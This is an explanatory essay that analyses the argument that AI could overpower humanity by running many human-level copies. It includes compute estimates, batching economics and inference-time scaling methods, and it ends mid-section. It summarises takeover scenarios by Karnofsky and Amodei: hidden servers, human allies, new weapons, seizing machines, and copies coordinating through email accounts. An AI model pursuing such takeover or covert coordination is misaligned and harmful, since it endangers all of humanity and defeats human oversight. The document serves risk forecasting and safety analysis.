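# Inference-time scaling and the argument that AI could take over by running many copies

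## What does the many-copies argument claim?

According to the many-copies argument, AI could become able to overpower humanity without being much more intelligent than a person. Building an AI system that works as well as a skilled human would take a very large amount of computing hardware. The same hardware could then run hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of the system at once. If that many copies acted together, the rest of the world might not be able to resist them. Holden Karnofsky set out the argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes.

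Inference-time scaling means using more computation on each task to get a better result from the same AI system. It affects the many-copies argument because hardware that one copy uses to think for longer cannot run a second copy at the same time. The first systems to match skilled people might therefore be few and expensive, though cheaper methods could make them numerous later. A system already in use might also become more capable when its users give it more computation per task.

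### Training, running and copying

Most current AI systems are neural networks, long sequences of multiplications and additions whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. For example, a speech-recognition system receives a recording, guesses the words, is given the right answer and adjusts its internal wiring, and it repeats this millions of times. Running the trained model, called inference, uses the numbers without changing them.

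A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and it makes one pass through its parameters for each token it writes. Engineers measure computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and hardware speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). In a simple network, each parameter does roughly one multiplication and one addition per pass (Cotra, 2020, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*), so a pass takes about two FLOP per parameter. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.) Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count toward the computation.

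A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 200 billion FLOP per token. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list of rough estimates, gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. With that much compute, the hypothetical model could write about 180 trillion tokens, or 135 trillion words. A person talking nonstop at 2.5 words a second, Cotra's figure for ordinary conversation, would need about 1.7 million years to say that many words.

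Training an AI produces a file. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but it has to be loaded onto chips to do any work, and each running copy takes up some of the chips' capacity. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas underlie much of this argument, said that a human child has to learn everything from scratch, whereas a new chip that receives the file runs an AI as capable as the others. A "copy" here means one running instance with its own task and working context, and the number of copies depends only on hardware.

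Many recent models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, in which they try out steps, check them and start again. Each of these thinking tokens takes as much computation to generate as any other token, so a model that writes 10,000 of them before a 100-token reply does about a hundred times the work of a model that gives a reply of the same length immediately.

### The five premises

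Karnofsky does not number his steps, but the argument comes apart into five claims:

1. Training a human-level AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it.
2. The hardware is still there when training ends.
3. Each copy works at about the level of a skilled human.
4. The copies can act together.
5. A population of that size and skill could overpower humanity.

For the gap between training and running, Cold Takes offers a homely comparison: what Microsoft spent on developing Windows against what it costs one person to run it. Cotra's report contains the actual reason. She estimates training computation as a product:

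$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here *F* is the computation the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to do about as much as a person does in a second. *H* is the length of one try at the task, in subjective seconds. The last term is the number of tries, and the constants *K* and *α* describe how it grows with the parameter count *P*. Since *F* is also the computation needed to run one copy for one subjective second, dividing the training computation by *F* gives the total length of the model's practice. On this estimate, the computation that trained a model could run it for as long as it practised, and the owner could use that time to run one copy for a very long time or a great many copies for a year.

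The argument's hundreds of millions of copies come from the enormous amount of practice that learning by trial and error takes. People become useful workers after perhaps 25 years of experience. If an AI needed only that much, the computation used to train it could run 25 copies for a year, too few to cause alarm. Much more efficient learning would therefore reduce the number of copies that a given model's training computation could run.

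The claim that the hardware survives training is the least controversial of the five. Chips outlast training runs, and companies keep adding to their stock. GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of that size in the same period. However, the chips may not be available to run copies. Lee argues that bigger data centers let laboratories do more and larger experiments and training runs. These compete with copies for the same machines.

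In Karnofsky's version, a "human-level" AI has no body but can do anything that a human working remotely from a computer could do. He suggests comparing each copy with unusually well-paid people such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. Shulman sets a higher standard, because he thinks an AI with every human ability and the advantages of software should perform comparably to the best humans rather than typical ones.

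The claim that the copies can act together has the weakest support. Karnofsky assumes coordination in his scenario and discusses how it would work in a footnote, where he writes that AIs have many options, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. This explains how the copies could communicate, but not how well a problem divides among a hundred million workers or whether the last ninety million would add much.

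Karnofsky uses "overpowering humanity" literally, to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He describes how they would do this using hidden servers, human allies and new weapons, but the intuition behind his argument is simpler. He imagines a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, trying to bring down our civilization using only the Internet. He thinks most people would worry about that, and should worry about disembodied AIs for the same reason.

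### Numbers in place of genius

The older argument for the same conclusion depended on an AI far more intelligent than any human. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who gave it its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers". It would design its own improved successor, break into software across the world, manipulate people's psychology, and invent weapons cheap enough to build quickly and strong enough to beat any army. A sceptic can doubt that minds can get so far beyond ours, or that such intelligence would achieve so much. Karnofsky finds Bostrom's case plausible but says the danger does not depend on it. The copies in his argument need be no more capable than good human professionals. They would win, if at all, by outnumbering people and having more resources.

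The parts of this argument were already in Bostrom's book, which distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Only one of them, quality superintelligence, means thinking better than humans do. According to the definition that Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* takes from the book, a speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The third form is collective superintelligence. Corporations are the closest existing thing to it, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, though Bostrom kept the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any current human group. A large population of fast copies could qualify as both speed and collective superintelligence. To qualify as the latter, it would have to get more done than humanity's billions of workers and very large organisations already do, so head count alone is not enough.

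The argument's figures come from a report Cotra wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to forecast when training a transformative model would become affordable. The report was not about takeover. Karnofsky took estimates from within her ranges for the computation needed to train a model and to run it. He calculated that the computation used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Cotra's forecast has held up only in part. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, she underestimated how fast effective computation would grow each year. That error mainly affects the date, because the many-copies argument depends on the ratio of training computation to running computation, which faster growth in computing does not by itself change.

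Shulman's part is harder to document because much of his influence went through conversation. Karnofsky thanks him for discussion of the 2022 post. On the podcast, Shulman gave a similar figure, saying that a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars would involve enough computation for tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds. He called a million identical researchers "a lower bound model", because in practice the owners would use part of the hardware for larger, more capable models and leave the easy work to many small ones.

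These people knew each other's work, so the agreement between their figures is weak evidence that any of them is right. Cotra writes that her report came out of discussions with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, but that the conclusions are her own.

### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei's essay about the benefits of what he calls powerful AI, summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems. By his definition, the resources used to train the model can run millions of instances of it. Each takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or slow software may limit this. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular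 jobs. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeated the definition in full and turned to the risks.

He then asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to assess the situation as a national security adviser would. If this country of geniuses chose to take over the world, he writes, it would have "a fairly good shot", by military means or through influence and control. The best counterargument he can think of is that the geniuses have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of robots. He adds that people already do plenty of things for others they have never met.

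This is close to Karnofsky's conclusion, but Amodei reaches it by assuming more capable AI, smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most relevant fields. A reader could therefore accept everything he says and still doubt that human-level copies would be enough. The millions of instances are also part of his definition, and his only support for the number is that it matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027 (a cluster is a group of linked chips that work as one machine). He gives no figure for how much computation each instance would use on a task.

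The 2024 essay also suggests an objection. Amodei argues that more intelligence helps only until something else becomes the limit, just as an air force short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Building hardware and running experiments take time. He expects intelligent systems to find ways around many of these limits eventually, so the objection is about how quickly the copies could use their numbers to gain power.

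### Could they, and would they?

Karnofsky and Amodei both separate what AI systems could do if they tried from whether they would try. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that "for some weird reason" humans keep designing systems that join forces to overthrow them, and postpones the explanation to later essays. Amodei says "the key question" is whether the AI would choose to take over. He rejects both the view that trained models cannot turn on people and the view that training must make them seek power.

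Karnofsky and Amodei differ on how much the capacity to take over matters by itself. Karnofsky thinks it should already worry us, because very few things could end civilization if they "tried", so the burden of proof is on whoever says that a new one is safe. Amodei moves straight to how likely a takeover is and spends most of his effort on that question.

The many-copies argument is only about AI systems' capacity to take over, so its arithmetic would be the same for systems that never wished anyone harm. Coordination is the one part that involves motive as well as capacity, because copies need both a way to communicate and a common aim to act together. The argument assumes the common aim.

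### Where longer thinking enters

Inference-time scaling weakens the claim that training takes far more compute than running one copy, because longer thinking increases the compute needed to run each copy. It doesn't change the amount of hardware available. The effect on running compute is easy to overlook in Cotra's estimate. She reasoned that a transformative model might need between 0.1 and 10 passes through its parameters per second to work at human speed, partly because people speak, read and type at between one and four words a second. That is reasonable if the model can do a second's worth of skilled work in a few tokens. If it has to write hundreds of thinking tokens to get the same work right, a human-level copy needs correspondingly more compute. Cotra herself notes that researchers can choose the number of passes per second.

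Because longer thinking takes more computation per copy, it also affects the claim that each copy works at the level of a skilled human. A model might match an expert when it thinks for an hour's worth of tokens and fall well short when it answers at once. "Human-level" then describes a model using a given amount of computation, and the same chips can run a few expert copies or many mediocre ones. Karnofsky allows for something like this in a footnote, saying that the owners might run fewer copies of a scaled-up model or more copies of a scaled-down one, with total productivity at least as high either way. However, he was referring to model size, and his headline figure assumes that copies can do human-level work without the extra computation for longer thinking.

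Shulman did not take that for granted. In the same interview, he said that a smaller model called more times can often match a bigger one, and that the bigger model is generally better value until the costs even out. He expected the systems that first speed up AI research to be "making a ton of calls to make up for being individually less capable". If a human-level worker of that kind needs a thousand times the computation that Karnofsky's calculation assumes, the same hardware would run several hundred thousand workers instead of several hundred million.

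## How many copies could the training hardware run, and how fast?

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies come from a single division, which he gives in a footnote to his Cold Takes post. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy working at human speed needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The training compute could then run one copy for

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}$$

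A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years. Karnofsky rounds it to 300 million.

Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training compute is about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036, and is near the 30th percentile of what she thought training might require if the model could learn from short tries. With her central estimates, each copy would need ten times as much compute to run, but Karnofsky says the total number of copies would still be higher because training compute would rise by even more.

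The result is an amount of running time, in copy-years, and it leaves open how many copies can run at once. That depends on how fast the hardware is, and so on how long the training took. A developer that gets through 10³⁰ FLOP in one year must own or rent hardware that does 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s, which is enough for 317 million copies at a time. If the run took only 90 days, the hardware must be about four times as large, and it could hold 1.3 billion copies. If the run took ten years, the figure would be 32 million. In general,

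$$\text{copies at once} = \frac{\text{copy-years}}{\text{length of the training run in years}}$$

Karnofsky's phrase "for about a year each" therefore gives the size of the population only if training also took about a year.

### The same sum for a language model

Karnofsky had to guess what a human-level copy would cost to run. With a language model there is less to guess, because the size of the model sets both the training cost and the running cost. On top of the 2 FLOP per active parameter that any token takes, training has to work backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change. That takes about twice as much again, so each training token costs about 6 FLOP per parameter. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens,

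$$\frac{\text{training compute}}{\text{compute per generated token}} \approx \frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

The compute used to train a model is enough to generate about three times as many tokens as the model read during training. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters in both training and generation.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. Meta trained Llama 3, a family of models released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The compute used to train such a model could generate 45 trillion tokens. If the training run lasted 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the same hardware could generate about 5.8 million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates human thought at about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 tokens a second. At that speed, the hardware could run about 690,000 copies at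 once.

Chips usually do useful arithmetic more slowly when generating text than when training, but the example assumes the same rate for both. Training processes large blocks of text together, whereas generation produces one token after another, which tends to leave more of a chip's capacity idle. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of near-term AI progress, Dean (2025) assumes that a leading AI company gets 30% of its chips' peak speed overall. He guesses 10% for OpenAI's service to customers in 2024. If the chips reached 30% in training and 10% in generation, the 690,000 copies would fall to 230,000. Other techniques raise the count. For example, a trained model can often run with its parameters stored in fewer bits than it needed during training, which lets the same chips generate more tokens.

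The 3*D* rule also treats training as one long reading of text. Newer models have a second stage, post-training, in which they practise tasks and receive scores for the results. Dean expects this stage to take at least 90% of the leading company's training compute in 2027. The number of tokens read is then a poor guide to total training compute, so dividing that compute by 2*N* directly is safer. Post-training adds compute without adding parameters, so it increases the number of tokens that the training compute could generate.

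Whether bigger training runs mean more copies depends on how developers use the extra compute. Suppose a developer gets 100 times as much and finishes training in the same time. If all of it goes into more parameters, each copy takes 100 times as much compute to run, so the number of copies doesn't change. If all of it goes into more training tokens, the compute per copy stays the same and the number of copies rises a hundredfold. DeepMind's researchers concluded in 2022, from their work on the Chinchilla model, that training compute is used most efficiently when parameters and tokens grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer following that ratio would increase both tenfold and could run ten times as many copies.

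Developers do not always follow the Chinchilla recipe. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on more than 200 tokens per parameter. With the same compute, the recipe would have produced a model of about 230 billion parameters trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. The same chips could run more than three times as many copies of the smaller model.

### Published estimates

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (Finnveden, 2023) gives the most careful derivation for language models. To get a lower bound, Lukas Finnveden put the world's stock of AI chips at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and assumed that a quarter of it spent a year training one model by the Chinchilla recipe. With the chips running at half their peak speed, he got a model of about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens a second.

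Finnveden called this a lower bound because either a smaller or a larger model would raise the count. A smaller model would need less compute per token, so a quarter of the world's chips could generate more tokens with it. A larger model would need more chips and more training data, and those chips could also generate more tokens. The bound holds only while models keep learning as slowly as they did under the Chinchilla recipe. He also warned that a quarter is probably too much, because many of the world's chips have too little memory for a model that size.

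In his larger cases, the hardware that trained a 100-trillion-parameter model over a year could process 200 million tokens a second, and the hardware for a quadrillion-parameter model could process 2 billion. He also considered a model that learns from hour-long tasks, taking only one lesson from each, as in some of Cotra's scenarios. Hardware that trained the 100-trillion-parameter model this way in three months could process the equivalent of about a trillion tokens a second.

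Finnveden expected a period of many mediocre or specialised AIs before any smart ones, because of the figure of 23 million tokens a second. Far fewer than 23 million people do AI research, so if each token were worth as much as a second of a researcher's time, AI systems would already be doing far more of the research than people. They would have overtaken people earlier, when the average token was worth much less. This assumes, as he says in a footnote, that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If it takes 100 tokens to replace one second of a researcher's work, then 23 million tokens a second replace 230,000 researchers.

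In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous devrandom (2024) started instead from the speed of actual chips. The post estimated that an Nvidia H100, then the standard AI chip, generates about 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 when it serves many users at once. Meta trained the model on about 24,000 of these chips, which together could generate 48 million tokens a second, enough for 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second each. The post gave a figure of 1.6 million, which requires 30 tokens a second per copy, and a commenter pointed out that devrandom had mixed up the two speeds.

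The figure of 48 million tokens a second is much higher than the 5.8 million in the worked example, which also used Llama 3's training data, because the worked example assumes a longer training run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak. At 30% of that, 24,000 of them would need about ten days to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Spreading 45 trillion tokens over ten days gives 51 million a second, very close to devrandom's figure, which was calculated differently. Meta's cluster was much larger than this one model needed, and a 400-billion-parameter model was still in training when the post came out.

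devrandom assumed that a human-level model would have the same ratio of training to running, and defended this with a comparison. A child takes in perhaps 10 million bits a second through the eyes, or 6 × 10¹⁵ bits in 20 years, whereas Llama 3's training text amounts to about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. People therefore don't seem to need less data than language models do, and a human-level model might not need a much smaller training set than today's. This is a loose argument. What comes through the eyes is extremely repetitive, and the copy count depends on how much computation the learning takes, which a tally of bits does not measure.

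Dean expects that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company will be able to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. His table for the last quarter of that year gives lower figures of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is well under half as many tokens in total. Both estimates rely on an inference chip that did not exist when he wrote, and on AI systems that do research well enough to shrink the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion within the year. Dean calls the hardware part of his forecast "uncertain but informed" and says the later parts depend much more on the scenario.

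The table below puts the estimates on the same footing by dividing each one's tokens per second by 8.3.

| Estimate | Hardware | Tokens per second | Copies, as published | Copies at 8.3 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | The cluster for a 10³⁰ FLOP run lasting a year | Not stated | About 300 million at human speed | About 300 million, taking his human speed as given |
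| Worked example | The cluster for a 90-day run on 15 trillion tokens | 5.8 million | None | 690,000 |
| Finnveden | A quarter of the world's AI chips in 2023 | 23 million | 500,000 at 50 tokens a second | 2.8 million |
| devrandom | Meta's cluster of 24,000 chips | 48 million | 1.2 million at 40 tokens a second (corrected) | 5.8 million |
| Dean | 6% of one company's compute in late 2027 | 258 million | 600,000 at 430 tokens a second | 31 million |

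Karnofsky's estimate is roughly 50 to 450 times the three estimates based on language models of 2023 and 2024. Almost all of that gap comes from the amount of training. His 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, at 8.3 tokens a second, would produce 83 quadrillion tokens. By the 3*D* rule, a model would have to train on about 28 quadrillion tokens for its training compute to generate that many, roughly 1,850 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. If a run like Llama 3's were enough to produce a human-level system, its training compute would provide about 170,000 copy-years.

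The gap narrows in the other direction if we keep Karnofsky's running cost but assume a smaller training run. Dean projects a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the period from April 2026 to March 2027. At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, that compute would run about 6 million copies for a year, and at Cotra's central running cost it would run about 600,000. If human-level AI arrives after a much smaller training run than Karnofsky assumed, the first population of copies is probably in the hundreds of thousands or low millions, before accounting for longer thinking.

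### Trading number for speed

All these calculations treat the number of copies and their speed as interchangeable, so that 1,000 copies at 50 tokens a second count the same as 5,000 at 10. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) explains why real hardware can't trade one for the other at a constant rate.

To generate a token, a chip has to bring every active parameter from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Once there, a parameter can serve many copies, because they all use the same model. Operators therefore group copies into a batch that moves forward one token at a time together. For a model that fits on one chip, with short contexts, Erdil gives the time per token as

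$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *N* the number of parameters, *B* the memory bandwidth (the bytes per second that the chip can read), *b* the number of copies in the batch and *C* the chip's speed in FLOP/s. The first term is the time for reading the parameters and the second is the time for the arithmetic. The two go on simultaneously, so the slower one sets the pace.

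A chip roughly equivalent to an H100 reads 3.6 trillion bytes a second and does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For each token from a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, it takes 19 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one copy. A chip running a single copy therefore spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory and produces about 51 tokens a second. It could run 138 more copies in the same 19 milliseconds, each also at 51 tokens a second. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters, so adding copies slows all of them without increasing the total number of tokens per second. Erdil's formula for the best batch size is *pC*/2*B*, where *p* is bytes per parameter, *C* is FLOP/s and *B* is bytes read per second, which here gives about 139.

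Batching makes a large population of copies cheaper than it looks, since running a hundred copies on a chip costs only slightly more than running one. The copy counts above therefore depend on having enough work to fill the batches. A developer that wanted only a few copies could not use all of its hardware to make them run faster.

To get past 51 tokens a second on such chips, the operator has to split the model across several of them, so that each reads only its share of the parameters. The chips must then exchange partial results several times in each layer, and the exchanges take longer as more chips are added. In Erdil's simplified model, this delay grows with the square root of the number of chips. Generation is therefore fastest at a certain number of chips, and adding more slows it down. For large models, the chips in the fastest arrangement spend about two-thirds of their time communicating,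 and each token costs about three times what the arithmetic alone would.

For the 70-billion-parameter example, with 80 layers, Erdil's formulas give a maximum speed of about 320 tokens a second on 15 chips. Each copy runs about six times as fast as on one chip, but the hardware can run only a fifteenth as many copies. Erdil compared an early version of his model with commercial services and found that the fastest service using Nvidia chips ran a Llama model of this size at about 150 tokens a second, within a factor of two of the predicted limit.

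Long contexts slow generation further. A model stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess its whole context for every new token. The copies in a batch share the parameters, but each needs its own cache, and the chip has to read all the caches as well as the parameters each time the copies generate a token.

Dean considers a hypothetical 2027 chip that holds 17.8 terabytes and reads 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters, at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. He sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for the caches. He calculates that this is enough for 440 copies with contexts of 20,000 tokens, so a thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies. To generate one token for every copy, a chip has to read the parameters and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total, which it can do 45 times a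 second.

At the other extreme, Dean spreads each instance of the model over ten chips and has it serve only ten copies. The thousand chips then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. For his scenario, Dean chooses a configuration between the two extremes, with about 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips in early 2027.

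Both ends of this range look optimistic. With the dimensions he gives for the model (250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide), a full cache for 20,000 tokens at half a byte per number would take about 250 gigabytes. His 440 copies have 25 gigabytes each, so the model would have to compress its cache about tenfold. Some compression is common, but without it a thousand chips would run 44,000 copies. At the fast end, Dean assumes that communication between the ten chips takes no time. If each exchange took as long as Erdil assumes for Nvidia's hardware, communication across 250 layers would take about 4 milliseconds per token, and the fast copies would generate roughly 200 tokens a second instead of 1,350.

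Context length also matters a great deal for models that think before they answer. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimated in 2025 that a reasoning model of that year would generate about 50,000 tokens for a request and need access to about 100,000 tokens of cache, five times what Dean assumed. If every copy had a context that long, Dean's thousand chips could hold 88,000 copies instead of 440,000, each still running at 45 tokens a second. The 3*D* rule does not account for context length, because it counts only the arithmetic on parameters.

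Finnveden found in 2023 that large models generated at most 30 to 40 tokens a second, and that GPT-4 usually generated 20 or fewer. He could not tell whether later models would be slower because of their size or faster because of better chips. A reviewer who revisited his post after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models reported that 100 tokens a second had become common for leading models, perhaps partly because the models had become smaller. The reviewer also reported that specialised chips ran the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, at about 1,000 tokens a second.

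These specialised chips keep the parameters in much faster memory, but each chip has very little of it. A Cerebras chip reads 21,000 terabytes a second, according to Dean's table, nearly 6,000 times as much as an H100. But it holds only 44 gigabytes, so Dean's 5-terabyte model would need more than a hundred of them just to store its parameters, without any context. These chips therefore suit a small number of very fast copies. A developer that wanted both many copies and very fast ones would have to buy separate machines for each.

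*LLMs can be faster*, a note on the website of the essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that AI systems no more intelligent than people could still think much faster, because electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons and no law of nature limits thought to human speed. If a person thinks at 8.3 tokens a second, a model running at even 100 tokens a second is twelve times as fast. That comparison holds only if a token of the model's output does as much as a token of human thought. A copy that needs twelve times as many tokens for the same work would take as long as a person.

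Copies also save time when they read, because a model can process all the text in its context at once instead of token by token. Finnveden suggests that an AI could use this by splitting into ten copies, having each follow a different line of thought, letting them all read everything the others wrote, and then repeating the process. If the task can be divided, several slower copies could do part of a fast copy's work this way.

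### Which chips count?

Karnofsky's calculation compares two amounts of compute and doesn't account for who has the chips after training. A company that owns its cluster can switch it from training to running copies at little extra cost. A company that rents its cluster must keep paying, and it may have spent nearly all its money on training. If training took 99% of the budget, the remaining 1% would pay for about 3 million of Karnofsky's 317 million copy-years.

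That would still be a large workforce, and the company could probably get more. A developer that can afford twice the cost of training can train the system and then run the full population. One that can't would find it much easier to raise the money once it had a working human-level system to show investors. Computing also gets cheaper, so somebody else could soon afford both. On this view, the original count only requires that twice the training compute be available somewhere in the world.

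An owner with plenty of chips also has uses for them other than running AI researchers. In Dean's forecast for the last quarter of 2027, the leading company uses 35% of its compute for research experiments, 22% for generating training data, 20% for training runs and 13% for serving customers. The copies doing its AI research use 6%. He does not expect that share to grow, because the company would have no spare chips to test the extra copies' ideas. Serving customers and generating data also involve running models, so the total number of copies would be higher than his figure for researchers. An owner that treated the copies as its most valuable product could divide its compute differently.

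Counting only the copies that the training cluster could run may also give far too low a total. A company whose copies could do the work of skilled professionals could use their earnings to rent more chips, and it could outbid nearly every other customer because few would get as much value from a chip. Cold Takes makes this point in passing and suggests that the population could soon reach billions. Finnveden's lower bound relies on a similar assumption. He expects the world to devote at least a quarter of its AI chips to human-level systems if it has the option, whether the developer buys the chips, sells the software or loses it to a government. If somebody stole the model and published it, anyone with suitable hardware could also run it without the developer's permission.

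All of this would take time. Cloud companies have contracts with other customers who need the machines. The developer's earnings depend on how quickly other firms learn to use the copies. A government might refuse to let the model run on hardware outside its control. Rival developers may also be only a few months behind. If so, their own human-level systems would occupy much of the remaining hardware, and the world would have the same number of copies, but of several different models.

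In Dean's forecast, counting every AI chip in the world instead of only the training cluster multiplies the number of copies by about 20 in 2026 and early 2027, and by 28 in late 2027. He expects the largest training run of 2026 and early 2027 to use 36% of the leading company's compute, and that company to have 14% of the world's, so the run would occupy about 5% of all AI chips. He expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

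A factor of 20 or 28 would turn the worked example's 690,000 copies into 14 to 19 million, if the example's cluster held the same share of the world's chips. How much of that increase to assume depends mostly on how long ago training ended. In the first weeks after training, the copies would run on whatever part of the cluster the developer could spare. A year later, or after a theft, the training cluster could be a small part of the hardware available to the copies.

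## What does more thinking on each task buy?

The copy counts above convert tokens into workers at a fixed rate, but how much a copy achieves also depends on how many tokens it spends on each task. Researchers can use extra computation to improve results in three main ways. They can let the model reason for longer before it answers, have it attempt the task many times and choose one attempt, or use a second model to steer its search.

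### Longer reasoning, more attempts and guided search

A model that answers immediately can do very little computation on a hard problem. Thinking tokens let it do more. The model also reads its earlier steps before writing the next one, so it can build on its intermediate results.

Models need training to use extra thinking well. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that asking an ordinary model to revise its own wrong answers to competition mathematics problems did not work, so they trained one specifically for it. OpenAI's o1, released the same year, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, the kind of scored practice that developers use in post-training.

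With repeated attempts, the model starts the task afresh each time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. Somebody still has to find the right answer among the 500, which is easy for a computer program with a good set of tests or a proof that software can verify line by line. Without such a check, if an attempt is picked at random, the chance of success is still 1%.

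Majority voting, which picks the model's most common answer, helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If the right answer comes up 1% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 5% of the time, sampling more answers makes that wrong answer more likely to be picked.

In guided search, a scoring model scores unfinished solutions. The system generates several possible first steps, drops those with low scores, continues from the rest and repeats the process. This wastes less computation on attempts that go wrong early. To train such a scorer without human labels, Snell and colleagues ran the language model many times from each intermediate step to estimate how likely that step was to lead to a right answer.

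A thorough search can also find wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. When Snell and colleagues first trained a scorer on a published set of human judgements, even picking the highest-scoring of many complete answers exploited its errors.

The methods also differ in speed. A model has to write a long chain of reasoning one token after another, whereas separate attempts can run at the same time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on mathematics problems with a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer chains used fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but parallel attempts with majority voting could reach that accuracy 1.6 times faster. An owner with spare chips and little time might therefore prefer parallel attempts, even though they use more tokens.

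### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of repeated attempts. One of its tests was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, where the model has to edit the code so that the project's tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

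The model's chance of success must have varied greatly from one problem to another, because it still failed on 44% of them after 250 attempts. If its chance had been 15.9% on every problem, that many attempts would have solved practically all of them. This variation also helps explain why the gains come slowly. The first few attempts solve the problems that are easy for the model, and each tenfold increase in attempts then adds problems on which its chance is about ten times lower. Across several tasks and models, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase, over as many as four orders of magnitude.

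Some of these gains were large and cheap. Five attempts per bug report by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of them for about $11 in total, while single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of programming-contest problems after 10,000 attempts. The Pythia models, which were trained on less code, solved none of the contest problems with the same number of attempts, which is the result the formula gives for any *k* when *p* is zero.

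All these figures assume perfect selection, because they count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Brown and colleagues also measured performance without an automatic check. On a set of mathematics word problems, a small Llama 3 model found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. When majority voting or a scoring model had to choose the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

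An imperfect check also sets a ceiling. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability *p*, and is wrong but passes the check anyway with probability *f*. If the system keeps trying until something passes, and every right answer does pass, then the answer it accepts is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+f}$$

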